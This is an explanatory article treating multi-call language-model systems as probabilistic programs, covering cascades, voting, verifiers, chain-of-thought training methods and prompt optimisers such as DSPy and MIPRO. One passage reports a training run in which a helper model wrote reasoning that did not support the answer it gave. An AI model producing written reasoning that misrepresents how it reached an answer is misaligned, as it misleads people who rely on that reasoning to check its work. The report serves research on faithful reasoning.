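# Compound language-model systems as probabilistic programs: analysis and explanation

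## Systems of several model calls, and what a probabilistic program is

A compound language-model system is software that sends several requests to a language model and combines them with ordinary code, document search, tools and checks. Many customer-service assistants, coding assistants and research workbenches have this form. Each request returns text that depends partly on chance, so two runs on the same input can take different paths and end in different answers. Computer scientists can describe such a process as a probabilistic program, which draws random values as it runs and so defines how probable each possible run is. With a compound system written this way, they can calculate, at least in principle, how often it fails and how strongly a passed check indicates a correct answer.

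### From a language model to a call

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and feeds the longer text back in, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, accordingly defines a language model as a function that assigns to every input string, the prompt, a probability distribution over finite output strings. A reply $y = y_1 \dots y_n$ to a prompt $x$ has the probability

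$$p(y \mid x) = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right] \cdot p(\text{end} \mid x, y).$$

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) derives this product from the probabilities of prefixes. The product makes the reply a random variable, like the result of a die roll but with strings as its values. Any exact wording is rare. For example, if every token in a 200-token reply has probability 0.9, that exact reply occurs less than once in a billion requests on average.

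The user can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, $T = 1$ leaves them unchanged, $T = 0.5$ raises the more likely token's probability to about 0.94, and $T = 2$ lowers it to two thirds. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1, and the distribution over replies shrinks to a single string. The randomness of the replies therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the network as a deterministic algorithm that outputs probabilities and the reply as having a definite distribution only after someone has chosen the rule for picking tokens.

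A *call* is one request of this kind, in which the model receives text and returns a sampled string. The model retains nothing between calls, so one call can affect another only through the program that connects them. A chat product seems to remember a conversation because its software sends the earlier turns again with each call. In Gross's pipeline, each prompt repeats the instructions, and prompts in the later repair rounds also include a log of earlier attempts.

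### Compound systems, tools and agents

The term "compound AI system" comes from a 2024 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog, in which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined it as a system that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as multiple model calls, retrievers or external tools. A retriever looks up passages in a collection of documents, and the program pastes them into a prompt. A *tool* is any other software that the system runs on text from a model, such as a calculator or a web browser. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists multi-agent systems, language-model pipelines and language-model programs as overlapping names for much the same thing.

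Who or what decides the next step matters more than the name. Zaharia and colleagues distinguish control by ordinary code from control by a model. One of their examples of control by code is Google's program for a multiple-choice benchmark, which follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. It samples 32 reasoned answers, returns the most common one if enough of them agree, and otherwise uses an answer produced without written reasoning. In an *agent*, the output of a model call determines what happens next, such as which tool to run or whether to stop.

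A recent system from Google DeepMind mixes the two. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for research mathematicians and walks through a session on the moving-sofa problem, which asks how large a shape can be and still get around corners in a corridor. The user first agrees on a research question and goals with a coordinating agent, which then starts a separate workstream for each goal, each with its own coordinator. One workstream searches the literature. Another has a model prove that a proposed computation would give a valid bound, then has a coding agent write a library. A third imports the library from a shared file system and runs the computational search on many machines at once. The system uses standard commercial models without special training. If the literature search missed a paper, that paper would also be missing from the prompts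 of later calls, and nothing in those calls would reveal the gap.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows how much the surrounding program can affect a model's score. The foundation tests models on abstract turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. It ran the same model in two harnesses; a harness is the program that feeds a model its inputs and acts on its outputs. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it had written for itself. The second preserved its reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations. At the highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second; at the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model,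 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize, an outside tester, also found a large gap. Outsiders cannot read the reasoning state that the second harness preserves, which complicates the description of a model call as text in, text out.

Most work on explaining language models studies the inside of a single model. Interpretability researchers record *activations*, the numbers that the network's layers compute for a given input. They look for *features*, patterns in those numbers that track something recognisable, such as a language or a tone of voice, and for *circuits*, groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Such work might explain why a particular call garbled a report. But an engineer cannot learn from it alone how often a garbled report leads to a wrong answer three steps later, or whether a check would have caught it, because the answers depend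 on code outside the network. With the two harnesses, for example, the activations surely differed because the inputs did, but the program caused the inputs to differ.

### Two coins and one observation

Surveys of compound systems contain little that can be used in calculations. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) represents a compound system as $f(L, C, D)$, a function of language models, other components and a design. The formula only lists these elements and includes no probabilities.

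Probabilistic programs supply them. Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Programming*, describe them as ordinary programs with two additions, an instruction that draws a random value and an instruction that conditions on an observation. People write ordinary programs in order to run them; the purpose of a probabilistic program is to specify a distribution. Their first example tosses two fair coins. In slightly simplified notation:

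```
c1 = flip(0.5)
c2 = flip(0.5)
observe(c1 is heads or c2 is heads)
return (c1, c2)
```

The record of every random value drawn in one run is a *trace*. This program has four possible traces.

| c1 | c2 | Probability before the observation | Satisfies the observation | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/4 | yes | 1/3 |
| heads | tails | 1/4 | yes | 1/3 |
| tails | heads | 1/4 | yes | 1/3 |
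| tails | tails | 1/4 | no | 0 |

The third column is the *joint distribution*: it gives a probability to every combination of values. Adding up the rows that agree on one variable gives that variable's *marginal* distribution, so the first coin lands heads with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The observation rules out the last row. The other three add up to 3/4, and dividing each by 3/4 gives the last column, the *posterior*. This is Bayes' rule,

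$$p(X \mid Y) = \frac{p(X, Y)}{p(Y)},$$

with the unknown values $X$ (the two coins) and the evidence $Y$ (at least one head), so that $p(Y) = 3/4$. In the posterior the first coin has a marginal probability of 2/3 for heads. The coins have also stopped being independent. If the first one shows tails, the second must show heads, although no line of the program connects them.

An observation can also carry information backwards, from effects to causes. Holtzen (2021), in *Exploiting Program Structure for Scaling Probabilistic Programming*, gives a medical program in which a patient has a cold with probability 1/1000 and flu with probability 1/10,000, and coughs half the time if either is present and never otherwise. The program runs forwards from disease to symptom. After the instruction `observe(coughing)`, the posterior probability of a cold without flu is about 0.91, and the probability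 of flu rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 11.

Many languages also have a softer alternative to `observe`, which multiplies a run's weight by a score instead of deleting the run. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) treats this as the dominant practice in major languages such as Gen and Pyro, and argues that it can make programs ill-defined when the score is a probability density, which replaces a probability for continuous measurements. Strings have ordinary probabilities, so this problem should not affect programs over text.

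Probabilistic programs can also contain loops, which matters for systems that retry. Another program in Gordon and colleagues in effect flips a coin until it lands tails, then reports whether the number of heads was even. A trace can be arbitrarily long, but the probability of an even number is exactly 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

### The program, the distribution and the algorithm

A probabilistic program, its distribution and its inference algorithm are easy to confuse. The program is a text, and the distribution is the mathematical object that the text defines. Holtzen describes the meaning of a program this way, as a distribution over all its possible runs. The algorithm is the procedure used to compute or estimate that distribution, a task called inference.

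The program, its distribution and the inference algorithm are distinct even in the two-coin example. Gordon and colleagues show that replacing the `observe` line with a loop that tosses both coins again until at least one lands heads gives a different program with the same distribution. Different algorithms can also compute that distribution. The table above enumerates every trace and is exact. One could instead run the program 1,000 times, discard the roughly 250 runs that violate the observation and count how many of the rest have two heads. The estimated probability of two heads would typically be within about two percentage points of 1/3.

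*Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) explains that this separation lets programmers ignore the details of inference, and that a better inference algorithm improves the results of every existing program without any change to the programs. The separation also distinguishes mistakes in the program from mistakes in inference. More computation helps if the program is right and the algorithm is crude, but if the program misdescribes the system, even a perfect algorithm will compute the wrong number.

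Enumeration soon becomes infeasible, however. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) points out that the time needed to sum over the hidden characters of a distorted-text puzzle grows exponentially with the number of characters. Enumerating text from a language model is even harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Running a compound system once draws a single trace from its distribution, and in practice such samples are often all anyone has. Work on conditioning centers on algorithms that make better use of them.

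### Two senses of "cascade"

A *cascade* here always means a probabilistic program whose random variables include strings drawn from a language model, as in *Language Model Cascades* by Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022). The word already had another meaning, which a later paper with the same main title uses (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024). That paper studies a way to save money in which a small model handles every query first, and a *deferral rule* passes the query to a large model if, say, the small model gave its own answer a low probability. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one and receives a fifth of the queries, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, compared with 10 for the large model alone. The 2024 paper confuses the two meanings when it cites the 2022 paper among examples of this scheme. A deferral scheme is a short program with one branch and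 can be written as a cascade in the 2022 sense, but most cascades in that sense have no deferral rule and no cheaper model.

Readers may also confuse cascades with language models that write probabilistic programs. For example, someone may ask a model for a statistical analysis of sales figures and get back code in a language such as Stan. That code is the output of one call, a single string in a trace. In a cascade, the probabilistic program is the system around the calls, which a person usually writes. Dohan and colleagues raise the possibility of searching automatically for cascades that solve a given task. A model that wrote such cascades would be writing probabilistic programs that are themselves systems of model calls.

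### A help-desk system in three steps

A small invented example will serve for the calculations. A company's help desk receives a report from a customer. One call summarises the report, a second call drafts an answer from the summary, and a third call checks the answer and returns "ok" or "not ok". The real values are strings, but for now each step has only two outcomes:

```
summary = right with probability 0.8, otherwise wrong
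answer  = correct with probability 0.9 if summary is right,
                                   0.2 if summary is wrong
check   = "ok" with probability 0.9 if answer is correct,
                                0.3 if answer is incorrect
return (summary, answer, check)
```

A wrong summary can still lead to a correct answer, by luck or because the error concerned something irrelevant, hence the 0.2. The check is a fallible *judge*, meaning a step that scores the output of another step and may be wrong: it passes three in ten incorrect answers and rejects one in ten correct ones. It also depends only on the answer. Once the answer is known to be correct or incorrect, the summary has no further bearing on what the check returns. The joint distribution is therefore a product of three terms,

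$$p(\text{summary}, \text{answer}, \text{check}) = p(\text{summary}) \; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{summary}) \; p(\text{check} \mid \text{answer}),$$

and it covers eight possible traces. Real calls are less obliging, since a confusing report may trip up all three of them together. But with these five numbers one can already ask how often the desk answers correctly, how far an "ok" should raise anyone's confidence, and what would change if a person corrected the summary before the second call.

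## Writing a chain of model calls as a probabilistic program

The help-desk program treats each call as a coin flip with known odds. Dohan and colleagues showed in 2022 that the notation needs little change when each call instead returns a string from a prompted language model. Their workshop position paper argues that several prompting and training methods, published separately, are all short probabilistic programs over strings.

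### Named strings and hidden thoughts

The paper's language is a small extension of Python with an instruction that draws a string from a language model. The instruction's first argument names the random variable, and the rest are earlier values, which the software puts into the prompt along with any worked examples. The trace stores each string under its name, so a user can later fix a named variable to an observed value and ask about the others. Draws inside a loop need separate names, so one of the paper's programs adds the round number to each name.

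The basic example has a question, a thought and an answer. The thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, usually known as a *chain of thought*. In simplified notation:

```
question = (observed)
thought  = call("thought", question)
answer   = call("answer", question, thought)
return answer
```

With $Q$, $T$ and $A$ for the three strings, the program defines the joint distribution

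$$p(A, T \mid Q) = p(T \mid Q)\; p(A \mid Q, T).$$

Both factors come from the same model with different prompts. Each is a product of token probabilities, so anyone with access to those can compute the probability of a complete trace exactly. But a user usually cares about the answer and not about the particular wording of the thought that led to it. The probability of an answer is a sum over all possible thoughts:

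$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_{T} p(A \mid Q, T)\; p(T \mid Q).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because $T$ ranges over every string the model could write.

In the help-desk example the summary plays the part of the thought, and there the sum has only two terms. The desk answers correctly with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76.$$

A common shortcut for real strings is to search for the most probable thought and ignore the rest. In the help-desk example, this means assuming the summary is right and reporting 0.9. That ignores the fifth of runs in which the summary is wrong, which contain most of the failures.

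### Self-consistency as a sampling estimate

Sampling gives a better approximation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model answer the same question many times, each time with freshly sampled reasoning, and returned the most common answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the sampled answers, the share of votes for an answer $a$ is

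$$\hat p(a \mid Q) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the sum over thoughts, meaning an average over random draws. The program does the summing by throwing the reasoning away and counting only the answers.

The vote can differ from the answer reached through the most probable thought. Suppose a model has three ways of approaching a word problem. The most likely one, with probability 0.4, leads to 14, and the other two, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, both lead to 18. Following only the most likely approach gives 14, although the model reaches 18 in 60% of runs. With 40 samples, the estimate of that 60% would typically be off by about eight percentage points, which is usually accurate enough to identify the most common answer.

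On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 56.5% when it always chose the most probable next token and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The much weaker UL2 model went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its full text, which cut PaLM's score to 59.9%. The sum over thoughts suggests that these weights count probability twice, since samples already turn up in proportion to it. Long solutions then lose almost all influence, because any exact long text is improbable. Correcting the weights for length made them nearly equal, and the score recovered to 74.1%.

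The formula shows three limits of the vote. The vote estimates the distribution that the sampling settings produce, which for PaLM were a temperature of 0.7 and a choice among the 40 most likely tokens. More samples bring the vote closer to the model's most probable answer under those settings, whether or not that answer is right. Voting also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but two help-desk drafts will almost never match word for word, so a vote on them would first need *meaning classes*, sets of strings that count as the same answer for the task.

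### Verifiers

A chain of thought can contain a bad step and still end in a confident answer. Dohan and colleagues therefore add verifiers, which are judges of individual steps. After each thought $T_t$ a verifier draws a label $V_t$, with 1 for valid. For $N$ steps, a run in which every step passes has the probability

$$w(A, T_{1:N}) = p(A \mid Q, T_{1:N}) \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t \mid Q, T_{1:t-1})\; p(V_t{=}1 \mid Q, T_{1:t}),$$

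where $T_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ thoughts. Given that every step passed, the probability of an answer is its share of the total:

$$p(A \mid Q, \text{all steps passed}) = \frac{\sum_{T_{1:N}} w(A, T_{1:N})}{\sum_{A'} \sum_{T_{1:N}} w(A', T_{1:N})}.$$

The denominator sums over all possible answers $A'$. In the product for $w$, the first factor is the probability of writing the step and the second is the probability that the verifier approves it. A three-step argument keeps 73% of its original weight if each step has an approval probability of 0.9. If the last step's approval probability is only 0.2, the argument keeps 16%.

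The program conditions on the verifier returning "valid", which is a weaker condition than the steps being valid. If the verifier tends to accept a certain kind of mistake, the posterior will shift towards steps that contain it.

The paper also describes a one-step procedure that generates $K$ answers, scores each with the verifier and returns the one with the highest score. It presents this as an illustration of the same idea, but picking the top score is a different operation from conditioning. Suppose a model gives answer X 90% of the time and answer Y 10% of the time, and the verifier approves X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.9. Conditioning on approval gives X a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.09), or about 89%. Picking the top score from 20 samples returns Y whenever Y is among them, which happens about 88% of the time. If Y is wrong and the verifier slightly overrates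 it, picking the top score therefore usually returns the wrong answer, while conditioning still strongly favors X.

### Loops whose length depends on the text

All the programs so far have a fixed number of variables. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) shows why a programming language is more useful than a formula. Its method answers logic puzzles from a list of given facts. In each round, one call selects a few relevant facts and a second call infers a new fact from them, which the program adds to the list. The second call receives only the selected facts, not the question, so it cannot skip the reasoning and guess the answer. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method did better than a 280-billion-parameter model that answered directly.

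In the original version the number of rounds was fixed in advance, and Creswell and colleagues left the question of when to stop for later. The version by Dohan and colleagues draws the stopping decision from the model:

```
repeat at most 5 times:
    selection = call("selection", question, facts, deductions)
    inference = call("inference", selection)
    add inference to deductions
    stop = call("stop", question, deductions)
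    if stop is "yes": leave the loop
answer = call("answer", question, deductions)
```

One run may now contain three draws before the answer and another fifteen, but the program still assigns a probability to each run. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a similar stopping rule by training a model to judge whether the latest inference was enough to answer the question. If the model never judged an inference sufficient, the system returned "Unknown". Excluding those questions brought accuracy close to 100% on one set of logic problems and to between 84% and 88% on two sets of science questions. Explaining what it means for such loops to have a well-defined distribution requires the formal semantics.

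The structure of these programs also rests on the assumption that calls exchange only text. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (Bai and Eisner, 2025) drops this assumption to gain speed. Normally each call processes its whole prompt afresh. Their system stores the numbers the network computed for a message and reuses them when a later call reads the same message, which made the first token of a reply appear 2.0 to 6.2 times sooner. But those numbers depend on everything in the context of the call that wrote the message. The inference call could therefore be influenced by the question through the stored numbers for the selection, even though the text of the selection never mentions the question. The program would then show two variables as independent when they are not. Bai and Eisner call this information leakage, and they fine-tuned the model to behave more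 as it does without this reuse.

The programmer writes a tool call, such as a call to a calculator or browser, as an ordinary line between two draws. A calculator's output has probability 1 given its input. Nobody can write down the probability of the page a web search returns, but the program can still run the search and sample the steps that follow. For such cases, Dohan and colleagues point to simulation-based inference, a set of methods for models that can be run but whose probabilities can't be calculated.

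### The Twenty Questions experiment

The paper's only experiment is a version of Twenty Questions with a limit of ten questions. Alice knows a concept, such as "apple", and Bob asks yes-or-no questions until he names it or runs out. Google's LaMDA 137B played both parts with different prompts. Dohan and colleagues tried 40 concepts and sampled 50 conversations for each at temperature 1, for a total of 2,000. The program rejected a conversation if Bob wrote something other than a question. If Alice gave the concept away, the program replaced the word with "concept" before Bob could see it.

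The paper reports that 29% of tasks were solved. Its appendix lists 11 of the 40 concepts as solved, which is 27.5%, and no whole number of concepts gives 29%. The paper does not explain the difference or specify how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. The appendix describes the 11 as the least abstract concepts, although they include "love" and "beauty".

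The sample conversations suggest that the scoring was generous. A game counted as won as soon as the concept's name appeared in one of Bob's questions. In the game about "love", Bob asked whether the concept was an abstract one "such as love or happiness", and the program recorded a success. In another sample, an error in one call affected later calls. The concept was "television", but Alice agreed that it was a game, and most of Bob's remaining questions were about boards and cards.

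The stated aim was more ambitious, which was to condition on Bob winning as early as possible and infer which questions he should have asked. The experiment only ran the program forwards and discarded malformed conversations, and the paper acknowledges that it evaluates nothing beyond this kind of rejection sampling. It did not compare the program with a plain script that runs the same two prompts, and such a script would have produced the same conversations. The experiment shows that one can write and run a cascade, but does not show whether the probabilistic reading improves anything.

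### Learning from thoughts that nobody wrote down

This interpretation proved more useful in training. Datasets of questions with correct answers are easy to find, but few include the reasoning in between. In cascade terms, the question $Q$ and answer $A$ are observed, and the reasoning $T$ is hidden.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write reasoning and an answer for each training question and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, without the hints, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly.

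Dohan and colleagues interpret this procedure as similar to *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables. The expectation step fills in the hidden values with draws from their posterior, here $p(T \mid Q, A)$. The maximisation step adjusts the model's parameters to make the completed data more probable. Keeping only the thoughts that lead to the right answer is rejection sampling from that posterior. When no sampled thought leads to the right answer, the procedure uses the hinted prompt instead.

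The resemblance is loose, though. Zelikman and colleagues took the most probable tokens instead of sampling, so they got one thought per question and not a draw from the posterior. They also derived their method differently, as an approximation to reinforcement learning that maximises the expected number of right answers. The two goals treat hard questions differently. Expectation-maximisation works on the logarithm of the probability of a right answer. The gradient of the plain probability is

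$$\nabla p(A \mid Q) = p(A \mid Q)\, \nabla \log p(A \mid Q),$$

so it has an extra factor equal to the model's current success rate. A question that the model solves 90% of the time gets 90 times the weight of one that it solves 1% of the time.

Three of the authors of the cascades paper took this up in Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. Their method, TRICE, aims at the logarithm. When the answer can be read straight off the end of the thought, the gradient is

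$$\nabla \log p(A \mid Q) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid Q, A)\; \nabla \log p(T \mid Q),$$

an average over thoughts from the posterior. TRICE stores one thought for each training question. In every round it samples a new thought and swaps it in if it leads to the right answer; otherwise the old one stays. A question that the model solves one time in twenty therefore gets a new thought about every twenty rounds, and it keeps contributing to training in between.

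Across 27 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, TRICE averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for a simple alternative that samples several thoughts per question and trains on the correct ones. On GSM8K, the simple alternative scored higher than TRICE, with 77.9% to 74.7%, although the paper's discussion lists it among the methods that TRICE outperforms. STaR scored 53.5%. These results favour sampling fresh thoughts over reusing a fixed set, but it is much less clear that TRICE's additional steps improve the results.

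Phan and colleagues also report a failure that shows why the written reasoning can be a poor explanation of the answer. In another variant, they trained a helper model to write reasoning after showing it the right answer. In one run, the helper wrote nearly the same reasoning as a model that had not seen the answer, then gave the right answer whether or not it followed from that reasoning. The divergence between the two models was 0.61 over all of the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer.

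Later work also treats the thought as the hidden variable. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample directly from the posterior over thoughts and uses its samples for the expectation step. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train a second model to propose thoughts from a question and a hint, and maximise a lower bound on the probability of a right answer. They also find that common forms of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards weight questions by success rate, which biases training towards easy questions. They describe this bias as previously unnoticed, but Phan and colleagues had already derived it for STaR. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) mixes thoughts generated with and without access to the answer.

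Other researchers developed ways to program these systems. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), a planning model writes a probabilistic program that other model calls follow. This is close to the automatic search for cascades that Dohan and colleagues proposed. *PPDL* (2026) adds a scoring instruction to an existing prompt language, so that a flow of model and tool calls defines a distribution over traces.

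### Generation Networks

Engineers may want to state what a system should do before they have any way to compute it. Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman (2026) propose a notation for this, called Generation Networks, in *Graphical-Probabilistic Modeling of Generative Flows in LLM-Native Software Systems*. They start from one representative execution instead of the program. Their example is a tool that looks for the cause of a computer failure. It summarises the incident report, retrieves similar past incidents, and then repeatedly decides whether to look up one of those in detail or to name a cause. In the chosen execution, the tool looks up one incident and then names the cause.

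The first step is to draw this execution as a *data-dependency graph*. Each piece of data gets its own node, with arrows from the data used to produce it. The graph has no loop, because the thoughts from the first and second rounds are separate nodes. The second step is to treat each node as a random variable. The graph is then a *Bayesian network*, a graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. The three-factor formula for the help desk is a small Bayesian network. Designers can also add nodes for things that don't appear in any run, such as the true answer or a marker for whether the output matches it.

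They can then write requirements as formulas. One example concerns a system that generates test inputs meant to reach a particular line of code. The old design does this in one call. The new design first describes in words which inputs would reach the line, then generates one. Let $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ be true when the respective design reaches the line. "No regression" is the requirement

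$$P(C_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow C_{\text{new}}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. It says that the new design should rarely fail where the old one succeeded. A second formula, $P(\text{not } C_{\text{old}} \text{ and } C_{\text{new}})$, measures how often the new design succeeds where the old one failed.

The first formula needs care when systems are random. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if the old design works only 5% of the time, any replacement passes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, even one that never works. The formula can also reject an exact copy of the old design. If the design succeeds 80% of the time on every input, then in independent runs the original succeeds and the copy fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the copy fails the requirement at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The second formula also gives 0.16 for the copy, so the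 difference between the two is zero. In general, the probability of an improvement minus the probability of a regression equals the change in the success rate, so a designer should look at both probabilities.

A fixed graph of one execution describes only the runs that take the same path through the loop. Suppose the failure-finding tool names a culprit with probability 0.4 at each decision. It then finishes at exactly the second decision with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the graph of that execution describes only 24% of runs. The graph cannot give the probability that the tool needs more than three decisions, which is $0.6^3$, or about 22%, under the program with its loop. The graph's probabilities also differ from those of the calls. In runs that finish at the second decision, the first decision never names a culprit, although the call behind it does so 40% of the time. Anyone who fills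 in the graph with raw call probabilities therefore has to add as evidence that the first decision named no culprit.

Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman leave runs of varying length to future work. They offer the language mainly for communication and documentation, not for automated inference or verification, and they report no experiments. To check a requirement, an engineer would still have to run the system on suitable inputs and count. The same goes for their formula for choosing the worked examples $s$ in a prompt,

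$$s^\star = \arg\max_{s}\; P_{S=s}(\text{output matches the reference}),$$

where the subscript means that the designer sets the examples by hand. The formula defines the best choice without giving a way to find it. They compare it to frameworks such as DSPy, where the programmer declares what each call should do and software searches for the prompts.

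## Declarative frameworks and what their optimisers search for

Braberman and Bonomo-Braberman give a formula for the best worked examples in a prompt and leave the search for them to other software. Declarative frameworks can do that search. In these frameworks, the developer states what each step receives, what it should return and how to score the final result, and the framework chooses the wording of the prompts. Without such a framework, developers mostly find prompts by trial and error, and a prompt that works in one system may fail when the model changes. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) compares this trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand.

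### A two-step program in DSPy

DSPy is a Python library. The first two steps of the help desk would look roughly like this in it:

```
class HelpDesk(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.summarise = dspy.Predict("report -> summary")
        self.draft = dspy.ChainOfThought("summary -> answer")

    def forward(self, report):
        summary = self.summarise(report=report).summary
        return self.draft(summary=summary)

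optimiser = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=solves_problem)
tuned = optimiser.compile(HelpDesk(), trainset=old_tickets)
```

The *signature* `report -> summary` names a step's input and output, and DSPy expands these names into instructions for the model. A *module* turns a signature into a function that calls the model. `Predict` requests the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` requests written reasoning first, so replacing `Predict` with `ChainOfThought` adds a thought to the program without anyone writing a new prompt. The *metric* scores a finished run. Here, `solves_problem` might compare the drafted answer with the fix that staff recorded. The *optimiser* takes the program, the metric and some training examples, and returns the same program with better prompts. The old tickets used as training examples need a recorded fix, but nobody has to write example summaries for them.

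`BootstrapFewShot` is one of the simplest optimisers. It runs the program on the training tickets, keeps the traces that pass the metric and copies each step's input and output into that step's prompt as a worked example. This is rejection sampling, as in STaR. With the help-desk numbers and a metric that is always right, about 95% of the kept summaries (0.72 / 0.76) are correct. The others are wrong summaries that happened to lead to a correct answer, and a prompt with eight examples would contain at least one wrong summary about 35% of the time.

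Even so, the method worked well in the original tests. On GSM8K, two rounds of bootstrapping raised GPT-3.5's score with a one-step program from 25.2% to 61.7%. With the chain-of-thought module, the model scored 72.9% using bootstrapped examples and 72.4% using human-written reasoning. Khattab and colleagues also tested HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Their program wrote a search query, read the results, wrote a second query and then answered. It scored 31.2% with randomly chosen examples and 39.6% with bootstrapped ones.

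### The objective

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the optimiser's problem in a general form. Let $\Phi$ be the program, $\pi$ the prompts of all its steps and $\theta$ the weights of the models it calls. For an input $x$ with scoring information $m$, such as the recorded fix, the metric $\mu$ returns a number between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for

$$(\pi^*, \theta^*) = \arg\max_{\pi,\, \theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x; \pi, \theta), m)\big].$$

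Prompt optimisers leave $\theta$ alone and estimate the expectation by averaging over a dataset. Since $\Phi$ is random, the expected score on one input is itself a sum over traces $\tau$,

$$\sum_{\tau} p_{\pi,\theta}(\tau \mid x)\; \mu(\tau, m),$$

so the search amounts to fitting the parameters of a cascade. With a right-or-wrong metric, the search maximises the average probability of a right answer, like STaR, where maximum likelihood would use the logarithm. This can change which prompt wins. Suppose one prompt solves two training questions with probabilities 0.95 and 0.15, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.5. The second makes two right answers more likely, with a probability of 0.25 against 0.14, and maximum likelihood would choose it.

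The optimiser returns one set of prompts with an average score. It usually gives no posterior over prompts, which would show how many others might do equally well, and no posterior over what happened at each step of a failed run. The second is easy to calculate for the help desk. The probability of an incorrect answer is 0.24, and runs with a wrong summary account for 0.16 of it, so two thirds of incorrect answers follow a wrong summary. An optimiser that receives only final scores has the 24% failure rate but not this breakdown.

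The average is also noisy. With a true success rate of 76% and 50 test tickets, the measured rate is typically off by about six points. If 30 prompts all had that true rate, the highest measured rate among them would be about 88% on average. Developers therefore need fresh examples to find out how good the winning prompt is.

### MIPRO: choosing from a menu

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, an optimiser released in DSPy. MIPRO requires no access to model weights or token probabilities, and no labels for the intermediate steps.

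MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of worked examples for each step. Another model then writes several candidate instructions for each step, using summaries of the dataset and the program along with some worked examples. With ten candidate instructions and ten example sets per step, the two-step help desk has 10,000 possible combinations. A statistical model, the *surrogate*, uses the results of the combinations already tried to predict which others will score well. The optimiser tests a promising combination on a small random batch, updates the surrogate and repeats. Periodically, it scores the leading combinations on the whole training set.

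The surrogate is a Bayesian model, but it covers only the relation between menu choices and scores. It could learn that the seventh summarising instruction tends to go with high scores, but not that the other instructions produced summaries without the error code, because it never uses the text that passes between steps.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, with Llama 3 8B running the programs, and MIPRO had the highest average test score on five. On HotPotQA, it scored 46.4%, barely above the 46.2% from optimising the examples alone, while the original program scored 36.1%. Instructions mattered more in a variant with several conditional rules, which a few examples can't easily convey. The required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place, and optimising the examples alone scored 10.4%, compared with 23.3% for MIPRO.

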